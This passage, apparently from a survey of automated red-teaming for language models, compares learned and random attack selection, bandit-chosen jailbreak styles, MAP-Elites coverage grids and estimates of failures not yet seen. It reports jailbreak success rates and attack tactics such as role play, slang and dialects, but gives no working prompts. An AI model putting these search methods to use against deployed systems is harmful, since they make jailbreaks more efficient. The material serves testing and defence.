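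A good ranking may still lead to a poor campaign if the tests at the top all expose the same fault. *DreamTest* (2026), a method for testing AI agents in simulators, therefore separately evaluates whether the predictor ranks failures above passes, how many new failures it helps find within a fixed budget, and how many distinct kinds of behaviour those failures include.

### Learned and random choice from the same material

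Zymet and colleagues at the bank Capital One compared learned and random choice, running 10,000 trials of each. They took their requests and tactics from WildTeaming, an earlier system that combines them at random.

In each trial, the learned version, Adaptive Instruction Composition, draws 500 random pairs of a request and a tactic. It represents each request and each tactic by ten numbers. A neural network with only 2,201 adjustable weights predicts how likely each pair is to succeed, and Thompson sampling picks one. The attacker model, Mixtral-8x7B, writes an attack from that pair. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, labels the target's response, and the network learns from the label. After a success, the system blocks that exact pair, so further successes must come from other pairs.

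The two methods used the same requests, tactics, attacker model and judge, so the comparison isolates the effect of selection much better than CART's comparison with static replay. Zymet and colleagues tested two versions of the learner. In the cautious version, which they call "subtle", the Thompson draws vary widely, so the learner keeps exploring. In the aggressive version, the draws vary less, and the learner concentrates sooner on what has worked.

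| Target | Choice of pair | ASR | Successes | Distinct successful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Random | 25.2% | 2,521 | 2,408 |
| | Cautious | 36.3% | 3,626 | 3,021 |
| | Aggressive | 56.7% | 5,673 | 2,613 |
| Llama-3-70B | Random | 8.8% | 876 | 864 |
| | Cautious | 15.5% | 1,552 | 1,321 |
| | Aggressive | 45.0% | 4,500 | 1,052 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Random | 18.3% | 1,830 | 1,763 |
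| | Cautious | 24.7% | 2,465 | 2,240 |
| | Aggressive | 55.8% | 5,579 | 1,900 |

On every target, the aggressive learner had the highest ASR, but the cautious one succeeded on the largest number of distinct requests. On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive learner had five times as many successes as random choice but succeeded on only 22% more distinct requests. Finding each successful request took an average of 11.6 trials with random choice, 9.5 with the aggressive learner and 7.6 with the cautious one. A team that looked only at ASR would choose the aggressive learner, even if it wanted to know how many different requests the target would answer.

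The aggressive learner averaged more than four successes per request on Llama-3-70B, because the system rules out only the exact pair of request and tactic, and the same request can succeed again with another tactic. Each block of 300 successes contained roughly 230 to 250 different requests, but all 4,500 successes contained only 1,052, so later blocks must have reused many requests from earlier ones.

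These repeats still help a developer who wants to know which tactics work. The aggressive learner's successes on Llama-3-70B used 2,933 different tactics, while random choice succeeded only 876 times in total. Zymet and colleagues suggest that the targets' defences depend more on the subject of a request than on the tactic.

Breadth also depends on how many tactics the learner can combine in each attack. When each attack on Llama-3.3-70B used three tactics instead of one, the aggressive learner had fewer successes (3,711) but found more distinct requests (2,725). It also found more distinct requests than the cautious learner did with one tactic.

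Different requests may expose the same underlying fault. On Llama-3-70B, the average similarity between successful requests was 0.146 for random choice, 0.152 for the cautious learner and 0.240 for the aggressive one, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The cautious learner's requests fell into 14 subject groups, with 56% in the three largest (mental health, fraud and cybercrime, and medical misinformation). The aggressive learner concentrated more heavily on medical and health subjects.

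Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 may have flagged some safe answers and missed some unsafe ones, and false positives on answers about health could explain some of that concentration.

After 10,000 trials against one target, the team used the trained networks on a different target for 5,000 trials without further training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random choice | Cautious | Aggressive |
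|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 18.4% | 25.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 31.2% | 55.5% |

All four transferred learners beat random choice. On Mistral, the aggressive learner trained on Llama-3-70B did almost as well as the one trained on Mistral itself, which reached an ASR of 56.7%. On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive learner trained on Mistral reached 25.4%, compared with 45.0% for the one trained on Llama-3-70B. The cautious learner trained on Mistral did better on Llama-3-70B than the one trained there, by 18.4% to 15.5%, possibly because the 15.5% includes the early trials, when that learner had learned very little.

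Replacing Thompson sampling with an upper confidence bound changed the final success rate against Mistral only slightly, from about 78% to 75%. Increasing the number of candidates per trial from 500 to 1,500 made no measurable difference. The choice of embedding mattered more in this setting. The network learned faster and reached a higher success rate with embeddings from a model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together than with those from an ordinary language model. It also learned faster with ten numbers per text than with 50.

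Zymet and colleagues also report that their system succeeded on 93.4% of HarmBench requests against Llama-3-70B, compared with 67.2% for the best competing system. Their method allowed up to 150 attempts per request, so even an attack that rarely works could count as a success. The comparison did not include a version that chose at random, so it gives less evidence about prediction than the 10,000-trial experiment.

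The three targets are open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, and randomly chosen tests found hundreds of failures in each. If a target almost never fails, the network might have no failures to learn from.

### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind studied this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), using simulated agents rather than language models. They trained some agents to drive a car around randomly generated tracks and others to keep a humanoid body standing. A driving agent failed if it hit a wall, and a humanoid agent failed if it fell. After about 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

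They solved this by training the failure predictor on data from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed much more often. This data already existed from the agent's training. The predictor received the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track, and which version of the agent had faced them. To test the final agent, the system drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

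The table shows the expected number of episodes to the first failure for the median of five agents.

| Task | Random testing | Failure predictor | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The saving in time was smaller because the predictor also had to be trained. With training included, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

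**The assumption about related failures.** The method depends on weaker versions failing in similar situations to the final one. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which the chance of failure is

g(x) × h(θ).

Here g(x) is the difficulty of starting condition x, and h(θ) is the general weakness of version θ. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, the predictor can learn g from about a hundredth as many episodes as it would need with the final version. Its estimate of h for the final version may be far off, but this doesn't affect the search, because changing h raises or lowers all the predictions together and keeps their order the same.

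Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. If training removes one kind of failure and introduces another, a search guided by early versions will look in the wrong place. Zymet and colleagues' transfer results suggest that the approach can work across different language models. But adding a defence can change which attacks work best, as LlamaGuard did for GPT-5.2 in the study of 30 jailbreak attacks.

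A simpler way to use the training data is to rerun the starting conditions that made earlier versions fail, most recent first. On the humanoid task, finding a failure this way took a median of about 10,000 episodes, far fewer than with random testing but about 300 times as many as with the predictor. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of the old failures recurred, so the researchers had to switch to random testing. In driving, fewer than 20 of the old failures were on tracks that the test could include, and none of those produced a crash.

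Replay can miss failures entirely, because an agent may learn to handle the exact situations in its training data and still fail in slightly different ones. A red team that replays old jailbreaks can miss failures in the same way after the developer has trained the model to resist those jailbreaks. The predictor has an advantage because it can identify situations that no earlier version has faced.

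To limit the damage from a bad predictor when estimating failure rates, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the directed method. If the random tests find several failures, testers use the random estimate. Otherwise, they use the directed one. At worst, this takes twice as much testing as random testing alone.

The same arrangement works when the goal is to find a failure. If every second test is random, a useless predictor at most doubles the expected number of tests, from 110,000 episodes to 220,000 in the typical humanoid case. If the predictor works, the search takes about 66 episodes instead of 33, which is still far fewer than 110,000.

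### A cheap ranking as a baseline

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applied a Gaussian process to red-teaming chatbots and other generative models. Its method, Bayesian Red Teaming, searches a large pool of existing prompts. The main experiments allowed 20,000 tests on BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot with three billion parameters. The largest pool had a million prompts.

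The search starts with random prompts, then looks for new ones that should score well on

offensiveness of the exchange − penalty × overlap with earlier successes.

The system measures overlap by shared words and phrases, and adjusts the penalty as it runs to keep the successes varied. For each prompt, it calculates the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the score should exceed a reference based on earlier results, counting shortfalls as zero.

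Fitting a Gaussian process becomes slow as results accumulate, because ten times as many results require about 1,000 times as much computation. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted it to a varied subset of the results and chose new tests in batches.

They compared it with random choice and with ranking prompts by how offensive the prompts themselves were, which needs no replies from the target. A combined version gave the Gaussian process each prompt's offensiveness score as an extra feature, and another version could also replace a few words in the chosen prompt. The table shows the share of tests that the classifier scored as offensive.

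| Pool of prompts | Random | Gaussian process | Offensiveness ranking | Combined | Combined, with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% | 41.2% |
| Written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% | 72.3% |
| ConvAI2 conversations | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 45.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 40.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 66.4% |

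The Gaussian process beat random choice on all five pools, but the simple ranking beat the Gaussian process on three of them. On ConvAI2 and Bot Adversarial Dialogue, the combined version was hardly better than the ranking alone. A predictor that beats random choice may therefore be no better than a rule that needs much less computation, so testers should compare it with both.

The ranking probably had an advantage in this study because the classifier read the prompt and the reply together, so an offensive prompt could raise the score even if the reply was mild. Lee and colleagues ran a harder test with the offensive prompts removed. On the Bloom pool, random choice then succeeded 0.6% of the time, the ranking 3.1%, the combined version 6.4%, and the version with editing 15.6%. On ConvAI2, the combined version and the ranking tied again, at 3.4%.

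Editing produced the largest gains in both experiments. It gives the search many more prompts to choose from, and a second Gaussian process helps choose the edits. The main results include no version with random edits, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from prediction.

The overlap penalty seems to have worked. On the Bloom pool, the successful tests from the version with editing had an overlap score of 46.2, compared with 51.6 for successful tests found by random choice. An attacker model that the team had fine-tuned on earlier successes scored 58.9, and only 12.0% of its tests succeeded. However, the score compares wording, so it could count two paraphrases of the same attack as different.

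### Separating the choice of a test from its writing

Like CART, *Red-Bandit* both chooses a kind of attack and writes it, but its paper includes an experiment that separates the effects of choosing and writing. The system uses ten small add-ons to one attacker model, Mistral-7B, each trained to write in one style, such as role play, slang or historical scenarios. Training rewarded unsafe prompts without querying the target. During a campaign, a bandit rule chooses among the ten styles according to how often each has worked. Ten options are few enough for the rule to use simple success counts, and the attacker model provides the variation within each style.

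The target in this experiment was Llama 3.1 8B, and the table shows how often the first attempt succeeded.

| Attacker model | Style chosen at random | Style chosen by the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained for each style | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit added about 12 percentage points with the untrained attacker but three with the trained one. The test set had 104 requests, so the smaller gain amounts to about three requests and could be chance. Training may have improved the weaker styles enough that the choice of style mattered less.

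The comparisons with other systems do not separate the two effects. Atoxia, a trained attacker that does not adapt to its target, succeeded against GPT-4o on 48.2% of requests at the first attempt, while Red-Bandit succeeded on 29.8% with a UCB rule and 36.6% with an epsilon-greedy rule. Within ten attempts, Atoxia reached 82.4%, and Red-Bandit reached 93.3% with UCB and 85.6% with epsilon-greedy. These figures count any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so all of them are probably too high.

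The paper also proposes using the bandit's choices to diagnose a model's weaknesses, but its two selection rules often disagreed. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, epsilon-greedy used uncommon dialects in 71% of its tests, while UCB used them in 10% and favoured historical scenarios. Against GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy used slang most often, in 46% of its tests, while UCB used it in only 7%. A rule's frequent use of a style is therefore weak evidence that the target is most vulnerable to that style. Testers could check by running the same number of new tests in each style.

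An experiment with *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind system, gives clearer evidence on more recent models that prediction helps (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The system uses a Gaussian process to select existing questions that the target model will probably answer wrongly and whose results are still uncertain. It can ask the target these questions directly or give them to another model as examples for writing harder ones. The failures are mistakes in mathematics and general reasoning, not safety breaches.

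As a control, the team gave the question-writing model, Gemini 3 Pro, the same instructions with randomly chosen examples. They ran each method ten times against Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 questions per run.

| Method | Wrong answers, general reasoning | Wrong answers, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions, random | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Existing questions, predictor | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| New questions, random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
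| New questions, predictor's examples | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| New questions, no examples | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New questions, predictor's examples and a bandit for topics | 26.0% | 31.3% |

With the same model writing the questions, using examples chosen by the predictor instead of random ones nearly doubled the failure rate in general reasoning and more than quadrupled it in mathematics. GPT-5, the strongest of the five targets, answered 5.1% of general reasoning questions wrong when they were written without examples and 15.4% when the predictor chose the examples. In mathematics, the error rates were 3.2% and 20.5%.

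Direction did not always raise the failure rate. In general reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 30.3% of questions written without examples, compared with 26.0% of those written using a bandit to spread the topics. But the failures found without examples were much more alike, scoring 0.57 for variety against 1.00 for the topic-spreading method. Among existing questions, the predictor found more failures than random choice, but they were less varied (0.71 against 1.00).

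ProEval can start from other models' past results, much as Uesato and colleagues started from weaker versions of the same agent. But Huang and colleagues found that when they used ProEval to estimate a model's overall error rate, data from models that behaved differently increased the estimation error by up to 100 times. ProEval therefore groups models by their results on a reference benchmark and uses only data from models in the target model's group. If that group has fewer than three models, it makes no estimate.

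Predictors can also fail to help. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that an earlier family of predictor-guided estimators did no better than uniform sampling once the target's answers were longer than one token. Its own method groups questions by how much the meaning of a model's repeated answers varies, then samples more from the groups where errors are harder to predict. This reduced the estimation error, but only on tasks whose answers a program can convert to a standard form. Responses to red-teaming prompts are usually open-ended, and the paper warns that noise in scoring such responses can hide any improvement in the estimate.

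## Measuring what the tests have covered

A campaign can have a high attack success rate (ASR) because its tests keep exposing the same few faults. In Zymet and colleagues' experiment, for example, the learner with the highest ASR succeeded on fewer distinct requests than the cautious learner. Coverage measures describe how much of the test space a campaign has reached and how much of that space the target failed in.

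### Visited cells and failing cells

Visitation coverage is the share of cells in which testers ran at least one valid test. Failure coverage is the share in which they confirmed at least one failure.

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) measured both on three models, running 15,000 tests on each. They divided prompts into a grid of 625 cells, with 25 levels for how indirectly the prompt makes its request and 25 for how much authority the writer claims. Two judge models scored each response from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the highest of these scores was the severity. A cell counted as failing if its worst response had a severity above 0.5.

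| Target | Cells visited | Cells failing | Mean severity in visited cells | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 59% | 0.93 | 367 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 23% | 0.73 | 166 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72% | 0% | 0.47 | 213 |

Visitation coverage was highest for GPT-5-Mini, the only model with no failing cells. The metric is only a rough measure of the testers' effort, because a cell counts as visited after one test. If attacks in a cell succeed 5% of the time, one test has a 95% chance of finding nothing. Testers need 59 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure in that cell, or 5,900 tests to have the same chance for each cell in a grid of 100 such cells.

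The QD-score (for "quality-diversity") adds up the highest severity found in each visited cell. GPT-5-Mini, which had no failing cells, scored higher than GPT-OSS-20B, which had 146. Many cells of moderate severity can outweigh a smaller number of severe ones, so the QD-score is a poor substitute for separate figures.

Failure coverage is sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because one false positive is enough to mark a cell as failing. If the target never fails but the judge wrongly flags 3% of responses, about 46% of cells will appear to fail after 20 tests each. This is why the definition requires a confirmed failure.

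High failure coverage is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the testing method is effective or that the target is unsafe (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, *Jailbreak-Zero*, 2026). With the same number of tests on Llama-3-8B, Munshi and colleagues' main method found failures in 59% of cells and random testing found them in 5%. Testers can therefore compare two targets only if they use the same method and number of tests on both.

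### How the choice of cells affects coverage

A grid with fewer cells is easier to cover. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) required their search to find failures in all six categories, including data theft and misuse of tools. It found 47 validated failures in GPT-OSS-20B and reached 100% failure coverage. With the same budget, human experts found 12 failures, fixed templates 18 and a competing automated attacker 23. On a grid of 100 cells, the same 47 failures could have covered at most 47%.

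A grid may also contain cells that no test can reach. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used a grid of 216 cells, which combined six attack strategies, six text encodings and six ranges of prompt length. The search filled 36 cells (16.7%) on each of four models and stopped making progress after about 20 generations. Every attack used the same placeholder request, so some of the prompt lengths may have been impossible to produce. It is therefore unclear how many of the unfilled cells the search could have reached.

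Software testers have the same difficulty with code that their tools cannot reach. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues explain in *Reachable Coverage* (2023) that no general method can decide whether a given piece of code is reachable. Red teams can at least remove cells that are impossible by construction and list those they tried and failed to fill.

Jailbreak-Zero uses a stricter standard than one failure per cell. Its cells are pairs of a safety policy and a language, with 14 policies and 8 languages, or 112 pairs. Hu and colleagues define

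coverage = (pairs with more than N distinct successful attacks) / (policies × languages).

They allow 10,000 attacks per pair and set N to 1,000, so a pair counts only if more than 10% of the attacks on it are distinct successes. A few lucky attacks or judging errors aren't enough to make a pair count. But a target that failed 9% of the time in every pair would have a coverage of zero, the same as a target that never failed. Testers of a well-defended system would therefore need a much lower N.

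### Using coverage to steer the search

MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015, searches for the strongest test in each cell of a grid. It works as follows:

1. Run some initial tests and assign each to its cell.
2. Pick a stored test and alter it.
3. Run the altered test and score the result.
4. Store the new test if its cell is empty or if it scored higher than the test already there.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

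The stored tests form the archive. Each test competes only with others in the same cell, so a very strong role-play attack can't displace a weaker attack that uses misspellings. A search for the single highest score would drop the weaker attack.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to red-teaming language models. Its grid crossed ten risk categories with ten attack styles. The system picks a stored prompt and a destination cell, and an attacker model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares that answer with the one the cell's current prompt produced. Whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer stays in the cell.

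Rainbow Teaming favours destination cells where the stored prompt is still a weak attack. Thompson sampling on failure rates instead sends more tests to cells where the target has already failed. Rainbow Teaming therefore suits a developer who wants an example from every cell, but it may use much of its test budget on cells where the target is strong.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 archived prompts succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% succeeded against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Samvelyan and colleagues call this figure the attack success rate, but the archive holds only the best prompt from each cell, so the figure is closer to failure coverage than to the share of all attacks that worked. GPT-4 counted the final successes, but a different model had chosen which prompts to keep, so the count does not simply reflect one model's mistakes.

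Two simpler versions did worse on Llama 2. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other altered prompts only within their own cells. This suggests that an attack from one cell is a useful starting point for attacks in others.

### Comparisons with simpler searches

Munshi and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with random testing and with PAIR and TAP, two methods that use an attacker model to refine prompts toward a single goal. Each method got 15,000 tests per target.

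| Method | Llama-3-8B: visited | Llama-3-8B: failing cells | GPT-OSS-20B: visited | GPT-OSS-20B: failing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.3% | 30 | 0.8% | 3 |
| TAP | 41.8% | 255 | 25.6% | 68 |
| PAIR | 61.4% | 291 | 63.2% | 73 |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 370 | 36.3% | 146 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR visited many more cells than MAP-Elites but found half as many failing ones. On GPT-5-Mini, none of the methods found any failing cells. The paper reports that a fifth method, GCG, found 173 failing cells on Llama-3-8B, but GCG's visitation coverage of 7.2% amounts to only 45 cells, so the figures are inconsistent.

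The large gap between MAP-Elites and random testing on Llama-3-8B comes almost entirely from reaching more cells. Random testing visited 33 cells and found failures in 30 (91%), while MAP-Elites visited 394 and found failures in 370 (94%). Half of MAP-Elites' alterations shift a prompt along one of the grid's two features, so the method is built to reach new cells. A fairer baseline would pick a cell at random and write a prompt to fit it, but the comparison didn't include one.

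Shihab and Afrin (2026) compared methods on a much smaller grid in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. A process reward model scores each step of another model's reasoning, and developers use these scores to choose between answers or train models. An attack succeeded if it made a correct mathematical solution wrong and raised its score. The grid had 25 cells, covering five kinds of edit in five amounts, and each method had 45 tests per problem.

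MAP-Elites found successful attacks against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in 40% of cells. Random edits and a systematic pass through the whole grid each reached 48%, and a search for the single strongest attack reached 12%. In a second comparison on half of the problems, random edits and MAP-Elites tied at 40%. A tester with 45 tests can try all 25 cells. MAP-Elites is more likely to be useful when the grid is too large to try every cell.

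### Semantic spread

Two failures can be in different cells and still concern the same subject, or share a cell and have little in common. Testers can measure how much the failures differ in meaning (their semantic spread) without using a grid.

Hu and colleagues count a successful prompt as distinct only if its overlap with every earlier success, measured in pairs of adjacent words, is below one third. A paraphrase in new words would pass this rule, so they also convert 1,000 successful prompts to embeddings, group these into topics and count the topics.

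Hu and colleagues report a third measure, fidelity, which compares the generated prompts with those of real users. When the budget is fixed and the target is fairly safe, improving one measure tends to worsen another. A system can raise its coverage by relying on a few effective strategies, which reduces the number of topics, or by using phrases that real users would never write. They suggest prioritising coverage when looking for risks, topic diversity when collecting training data, and fidelity when estimating how often a product will fail in live use.

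The number of groups depends heavily on how the software measures similarity. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) grouped the same 3,139 prompts twice, once by comparing embeddings and once using a model that predicts whether one text implies another. Both times, the software formed groups by linking neighbouring prompts into chains.

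| | Embeddings | Implication model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 167 | 10 |
| Largest group's share of grouped prompts | 14% | 96% |
| Prompts in a group about another topic | 1.7% | 80.6% |

A red team could therefore report either 167 or 10 kinds of attack from the same prompts. The off-topic figures show that the embeddings gave the more sensible answer here. Testers should read a sample from each group before they rely on the count.

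Having more groups did not reliably improve the search either. Shelar and Desell ran each version ten times against Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 tests per run, and used the groups to decide which prompts to alter next. The version with the implication model ended with a median of two groups and the version with embeddings ended with 55, but the 50 best prompts from each had a median harm score of 0.80. A search without groups reached 0.60.

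Among the highest-scoring results, the embedding version had 21 groups that covered 20 topics. The implication version had 70 ungrouped prompts on only seven topics, and 34 of those prompts descended from one starting prompt about attacking databases.

### What a covered fraction can guarantee

After a developer repairs the failures that testers found, coverage is not a reliable measure of safety. Shihab and Afrin prove that a repair can cover 96% of the cells without reducing the worst remaining failure to 4% of its earlier severity.

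They define repaired coverage as the share of cells for which testers have established an upper limit on the severity of any attack after the repair. Training the model on one attack from a cell doesn't establish this limit, and neither does a new search that finds nothing. Such a search is evidence that the repair worked, but a longer one might still find an attack.

If the condition holds for a share ρ of the cells, then

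average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ),

where ε is the upper limit in the repaired cells, U is the worst severity in the other cells before the repair, and ζ is the largest increase that the repair caused in any of those cells. The ζ is there because training a model to resist one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. The formula for the worst cell is

worst severity ≤ the larger of ε and U + ζ.

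The share ρ doesn't appear in this formula. To see why, suppose every cell has a severity of 1 and the developer repairs all but one perfectly. The worst severity is still 1, whether the grid has ten cells or ten thousand, so no rule that uses only the covered share can guarantee a lower worst severity.

Shihab and Afrin illustrated this on an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew, with the highest set at 1. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and a simulated repair then lowered the severity to 0.017 in every cell the search had reached. The third column below uses their formula for the average, with ζ equal to zero because the simulated repair had no side effects.

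| Tests | Cells covered | Average severity is at most | Worst severity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At 96% coverage, 23 cells remained uncovered, and the worst of them had a severity of 0.62. The average severity was at most 0.04. Between 55% and 82% coverage, the worst severity did not change. This experiment involved no language model, so it checks the reasoning but doesn't show how quickly a real campaign would find its worst cell.

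Shihab and Afrin also tested a real repair by training the Qwen reward model on attacks they had found and then attacking it again on other problems. The number of problems with a successful attack fell from 8 of 54 to between 2 and 4, depending on the training run. The largest rise in score fell less sharply, from 0.33 to between 0.18 and 0.21. Training on attacks from random edits worked at least as well as training on the MAP-Elites archive, so the archive's variety gave no advantage here.

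Failure coverage can also mislead about severity before any repair. Attacks on a second reward model, from the RLHFlow project, succeeded in all 25 cells, compared with 10 for Qwen, so RLHFlow looks weaker by failure coverage alone. But the largest rise in RLHFlow's score was 0.005 on a scale of 0 to 1, while Qwen's was 0.294.

**A guarantee for the worst case.** To limit the worst severity, testers need to know how far any possible attack can be from one they have tested. They also need to know how quickly severity can change with distance. Shihab and Afrin's condition is

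worst severity ≤ ε + L × r.

Here ε is the highest severity among the tested attacks after the repair. The covering radius, r, is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. L, a Lipschitz constant, is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. If ε is 0.05, L is 0.5 and r is 0.2, no attack can have a severity above 0.15.

When they put estimates from the Qwen model into this formula, it gave 0.48 for 5, 10, 15 or 20 tested cells, because at least one kind of edit was still untested and r stayed at 1. The result dropped to 0.02 only when the tests included all 25 cells. They don't treat these figures as a guarantee, because L came from observed results and could be too low, and each cell contains countless attacks that nobody tried.

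The condition is probably too demanding for most language models. Munshi and colleagues found that small changes in a prompt could switch GPT-OSS-20B between high and low severity. Suppose two prompts are 0.04 apart, the width of one cell on their grid, and score 0.1 and 0.9. L is then at least 20, so an untested prompt 0.05 away from a harmless one could have any severity up to 1.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

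An ecologist who has caught some of the insects in a forest can use statistics to estimate how many species are still unseen. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same estimates to fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test is like a captured insect, and each kind of program behaviour is like a species. These estimates don't assume that similar tests have similar results.

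The basic tool is the Good-Turing estimate, f₁/n, which estimates the chance that the next test will show a new kind of failure. Good-UCB applies it to each cell. For a whole campaign, n is the total number of tests and f₁ is the number of kinds of failure that appeared exactly once. If 500 tests produced 12 such kinds, the chance is about 12/500, or 2.4%.

This works because a test picked at random from the 500 has a 12 in 500 chance of being the only one to show its kind of failure. That kind would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 499 tests. The next test is in nearly the same position relative to the 500 already run, so it has about the same chance of showing a new kind of failure.

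Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives a related formula for the number of kinds still unseen:

unseen kinds ≈ f₁² / (2f₂),

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. Suppose the 500 tests showed 30 kinds of failure in total, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice. The formula gives 144/12, or 12 unseen kinds, so the campaign has found about 30 of 42. Another formula in the same paper predicts that 500 more tests would find about eight of the missing kinds, and that the chance of a new kind on the next test would then be about 0.9%.

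If the campaign has found no failures, f₁ is zero and the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. Böhme solves this by counting all kinds of behaviour, including harmless ones. A first failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so its chance can't be higher than the chance of any new kind. If testers sort 500 harmless responses into kinds and 10 of those kinds appear only once, the chance that the next test shows a failure is at most about 2%.

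These estimates cover only failures that the judge can recognise and that this attacker model can produce. If the attacker writes only in English, a 2.4% estimate doesn't cover attacks in other languages. The judge's false positives can also raise the estimate, because an isolated mistake looks like a kind of failure seen once. If six of the 12 kinds seen once were mistakes, the correct figure would be 1.2%. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the kinds still unseen could be the most serious.

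### Why directed tests distort the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same source. A directed campaign violates this assumption, because earlier results determine which tests come next.

For example, suppose the testers in the earlier example chose their 500 tests at random, then ran another 500 on the weakest cell. They find no new kinds of failure, but nine of the 12 kinds that had appeared only once appear again. The estimate falls from 2.4% to 3/1,000, or 0.3%. That may be reasonable for the weakest cell, but the testers have learned nothing more about the rest of the test space, where the chance that a random test would show something new may still be near 2.4%.

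The estimate can also be too low because a directed search improves as it runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied this in fuzzers that use feedback on which parts of a program each input reached. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer gets closer to it, an effect they call adaptive bias. They found that estimates designed for undirected fuzzing substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who used those estimates to decide when to stop might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. They also introduced new estimates that allow for the bias.

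Adaptive bias seems to shrink as a campaign goes on. In his 2018 study, Böhme ran AFL, a fuzzer that uses feedback, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the standard estimates became more accurate with more tests. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, define the bias at a given moment as

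new kinds found by the next directed test − new kinds found by the next undirected test.

This difference should approach zero as the directed fuzzer runs out of easy discoveries. Other researchers have proposed that it becomes negligible once the number of kinds seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, which would give testers a simple sign that the estimates are safe to use. In February 2026, before running the experiments, Attanayake and colleagues published a plan to test this. They intend to compare directed and undirected fuzzers on real programs, and to use artificial programs in which they know how much code is reachable.

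Liyanage, Lee, Tantithamthavorn and Böhme studied how to predict how quickly a directed fuzzer will reach new code. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), their method reduced the average error in predicting how long it takes to reach a coverage target by 35% to 77%.

All this work concerns conventional software, where a tool can record exactly which code each input reached. Red teams rely on a judge and on a rule for deciding whether two failures are the same kind, so the corrections may not work as well for them. A simpler approach is to calculate the Good-Turing figure only from the reserve of random tests. This estimate is less precise because the reserve is small, but the selection rule can't distort it.

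### Coverage figures to report together

Shelar and Desell recommend reporting attack strength, group structure, semantic diversity and topic coverage together. The table adapts this advice to a directed campaign, using invented results for 1,000 tests, 100 of them random, on 100 cells.

| Figure | Example | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Visitation coverage | 97 of 100 cells | The number of cells with enough tests to detect a stated failure rate, and a list of the empty cells |
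| Failure coverage | 22 of 100 cells | The method, the budget and how people confirmed the failures |
| Worst severity | 5 out of 5, in two cells | The severity scale and the highest result in each cell |
| Semantic spread | 41 distinct failures on 17 topics | The rule for counting a failure as distinct and the similarity measure |
| Chance of a new kind of failure | 3% (three kinds seen once in 100 random tests) | The attacker model, because the estimate applies only to tests it can write |
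| Repair | 18 of the 22 failing cells withstood 60 new attacks each | The worst severity still found anywhere on the grid |

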